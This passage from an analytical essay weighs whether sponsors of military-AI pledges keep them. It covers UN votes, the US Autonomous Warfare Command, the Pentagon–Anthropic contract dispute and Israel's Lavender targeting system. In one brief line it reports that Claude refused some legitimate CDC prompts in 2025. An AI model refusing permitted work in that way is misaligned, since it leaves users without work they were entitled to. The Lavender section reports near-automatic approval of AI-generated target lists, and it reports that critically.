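A treaty would answer the objection that voluntary pledges lack legal force, and most governments in Geneva have said they want one. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross committee, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. Guterres had already set that deadline in July, in what *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* calls his "most forward-leaning statement to date". In August 2026, with no treaty close to agreement, the UN and the Red Cross repeated their appeal.

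UN votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided. On 1 November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes every member state, passed Austria's resolution on these weapons by 164 to 5. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views and did not open negotiations, so it was easier to support than a treaty would be.

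The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Even so, SIPRI notes that the experts there accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. Since 2023 they have been collecting points of agreement in a draft known as the rolling text. They had not settled whether the result should be a political agreement or a legal one.

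Voluntary pledges still haven't restrained armed forces. The question came up at a five-day conference in November 2026, during which the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On 21 November, the 128 parties to the convention agreed to start "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference president told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

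According to The New Indian Express, countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to bind themselves. The experts could therefore spend two years on a text and end up with another voluntary pledge. It would be narrower than the Declaration, covering only autonomous weapons, but Russia and China would be among the governments that agreed to it.

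States that want binding law sooner could leave the consensus forum, as earlier coalitions did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would probably get a firmer text, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties, and there is little reason to expect them to join one that restricts weapons they are now building.

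## Whether the sponsors' own programmes undercut the pledges

The Political Declaration doesn't call on states to stop developing military AI. It opens with the observation that more and more states are doing so, and adds that military use of AI can and should improve international security. The United States wrote the Declaration and is now reorganising its armed forces around AI and drones, which may look hypocritical but isn't by itself a breach. To prove a breach, a critic has to show that an army did something its government had promised not to do. The Declaration permits much of the conduct critics object to, and some of their objections concern matters it doesn't cover.

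### The American build-up

American policy on autonomous weapons is older than the Declaration. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, three weeks before the summit in The Hague. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, the directive's requirements are meant to reduce the risk that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon fails and attacks the wrong target, and to limit the harm if one does.

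Neither the directive nor the Declaration was meant to slow the army down. At the summit, Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, called the American approach "responsible speed". Requirements for autonomous weapons also depend on which weapons count as autonomous, and Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on this.

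Since 2025 the United States has mostly emphasised speed. Hegseth's "AI-first" memorandum of January 2026 has a passage on responsible AI under a heading that favours less "Utopian Idealism" and more "Hard-Nosed Realism". In that passage he ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In June the president told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The chatbot portal GenAI.mil is intended, by Kampmark's account, for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, though much of its use is presumably office work.

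The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is closer to what worries campaigners. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the command, which is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

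Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials who wrote the memo noted that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if it doesn't. They described the command's mission as building affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement includes nothing about testing or human control, but it is only one sentence long, so the omission is weak evidence about either. Unmanned systems aren't necessarily autonomous, since soldiers fly many drones by remote control.

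The Declaration permits all of these programmes. The Pentagon would breach it only through how it ran them, for example if it skipped rigorous testing or senior oversight when fielding a drone that picks its own targets. The announcements don't show that it has done so.

The US military has confirmed that it uses AI in the Iran conflict and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Getto (2026) suggests that AI may have misidentified the target in an American strike on a school in Iran that killed more than 170 people. Getto gives no evidence that software chose the target. If software did choose it, and the Pentagon had skimped on testing or training, the United States would have seriously breached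 its own Declaration.

The clearest American breach concerns diplomacy rather than weapons. The endorsing states declared that they "will" continue discussions among themselves, but the United States, which convened the meetings, let them lapse in 2025. The states also undertook to promote the Declaration's measures in other forums. The American vote against UN talks on military AI later in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that promise, although the resolution concerned the talks and not the measures.

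Congress could impose limits that the Pentagon would find harder to drop. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) reported a first step towards such limits, though the rules were still far from becoming law.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and at first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million while both limits were in force.

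The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

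The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say in how the armed forces fight. Meeting Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

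The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. In its view, a company may refuse military business but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

That is a reasonable argument for changing suppliers, but the government went much further. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even unrelated business. Days later the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One of the two laws it used dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about adversaries sabotaging military computer systems. Hegseth had also threatened to do nearly the opposite, by declaring Anthropic essential to national security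 and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

The courts have disagreed, partly because they applied different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused the 2010 law. She found it undisputed that the company cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

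On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about overly constrained models shutting down mid-operation. Lin's finding doesn't fully resolve this concern, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a task even if nobody at the company can switch it off. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude had similarly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

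ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the second law covers, but Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans.

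Very little of this breaks the Declaration. It permits lethal autonomous weapons and doesn't mention surveillance of a country's own people, so it contains neither of Anthropic's limits. It also doesn't cover how a government treats its suppliers.

The demand for "any lawful use" comes closer to breaching the Declaration, under which states should give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and test it for those uses. But a contract only settles what the Pentagon may do with the software. Officials could still define and test each use before a system goes into service, and would break the pledge only if they didn't. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test and evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. That is roughly what the Declaration calls for, though the Pentagon would have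 good reasons to test the models without it.

The dispute still damages the pledges' credibility. Part of Amodei's objection was that the technology was not reliable enough for a particular use, which is the kind of problem the Declaration's measures on testing and safeguards are supposed to catch. Michael discussed the substance with him by email for three months, but in the end Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its limits or face punishment.

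### Lavender

Israel did not sponsor any of these agreements, so its use of Lavender can't be evidence of a sponsor's hypocrisy. The case is more useful for testing what the Declaration would require of an army that used such a system.

According to Kampmark, Lavender rated people crudely by their affiliation with armed groups, and the Israeli army was using it within the first weeks of the Gaza war. The army's other systems included the Gospel, which also generates target lists, and Where's Daddy?, which tracked individuals before a strike.

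Some officers reported checks of 20 seconds per target. At that rate, one person could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the error rate the officers mentioned applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. These figures are rough because the officers didn't say every check was that short. Not everyone on the list was attacked, either. But the figures make it hard to believe that the review caught many errors. Getto calls approving a thousand recommendations a day rubber-stamping, and notes that human rights investigators questioned whether meaningful review in Gaza was possible.

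Lavender may fall outside the Declaration if it is only a database, as the Israeli military maintains. The Declaration text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as machines doing work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or generating recommendations. A database that analysts only search would not obviously fit that description, but Lavender clearly fits it if the officers are right.

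Israel made no pledge in The Hague, and it is uncertain whether it ever endorsed the Political Declaration. As of 30 October 2023, more than three weeks into the war, the United States had not announced any endorsements, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. Even if Israel endorsed the Declaration later, it would therefore be wrong to accuse it of breaking the Declaration in those weeks, however bad the reported conduct was.

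Judged by the Declaration anyway, the reported practice does badly. The Declaration says personnel should exercise "appropriate care", and such brief checks are hard to defend as care when the person checking knows how often the software is wrong. But the text sets no minimum, so an army could insist that its checks were appropriate. The training measure would not have helped much either, since these officers apparently understood the system's limitations and approved the targets regardless.

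The most serious allegation is that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. None of the ten measures limits civilian deaths, so that allegation is a matter for humanitarian law.

### Limiting weapons while building them

Defenders of the pledges can reply that arms control is normally an agreement among states that have the weapons. Getto's example is the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans would stay in control of nuclear decisions. The same promise would have been worthless from two countries without nuclear weapons. Building military AI therefore does not disqualify a government from proposing rules for it.

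It doesn't fully answer the complaint about who writes the rules. When rivals negotiate, each tries to restrict the other, so the result usually restricts both. The United States drafted the Declaration without a rival pressing for tighter restrictions. Agreements between rivals don't always last, either. Getto writes that the Trump administration has rolled back the nuclear understanding.

A government can also build a weapon and sincerely limit how its soldiers use it. Armies routinely do this with rules of engagement, and Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea to autonomous weapons. So endorsing the Declaration does not contradict setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. To judge whether the limits are sincere, outsiders would need to see a case where they stopped or delayed a weapon that the Pentagon badly wanted, and any such case is likely to be secret. The Anthropic dispute is not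 quite a test of this, because the limits came from a company, but it does suggest that the Pentagon's present leaders have little patience for restrictions that go beyond the law.

The argument from rivalry is harder to dismiss. Hegseth's memorandum presents rapid adoption as a way to stay ahead of America's adversaries, and a country that gave up a useful weapon alone might give its rivals an advantage. Even Getto, who wants enforceable restrictions, concedes that American safeguards will mean little if other countries keep racing.

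But this argument doesn't justify everything its supporters use it to defend. Testing and training rarely help a rival, because a weapon that misidentifies its targets endangers the army that owns it. Competition with China doesn't explain why the Pentagon would insist on freedom to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. It doesn't explain the treatment of Anthropic very well either. If many other vendors were willing to supply AI without limits, as Hegseth said, the Pentagon could have bought from them without falling far behind any rival.

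Rivalry is also a reason to negotiate, because a limit that both sides accept gives neither an advantage. Yet the United States has voted against UN talks and let its own meetings lapse. A shared limit works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it, and neither the Declaration nor the REAIM texts provide a way to check. A government that wanted to keep its pledge would still have to guess what its rivals were doing, and its generals would probably advise it to assume the worst.
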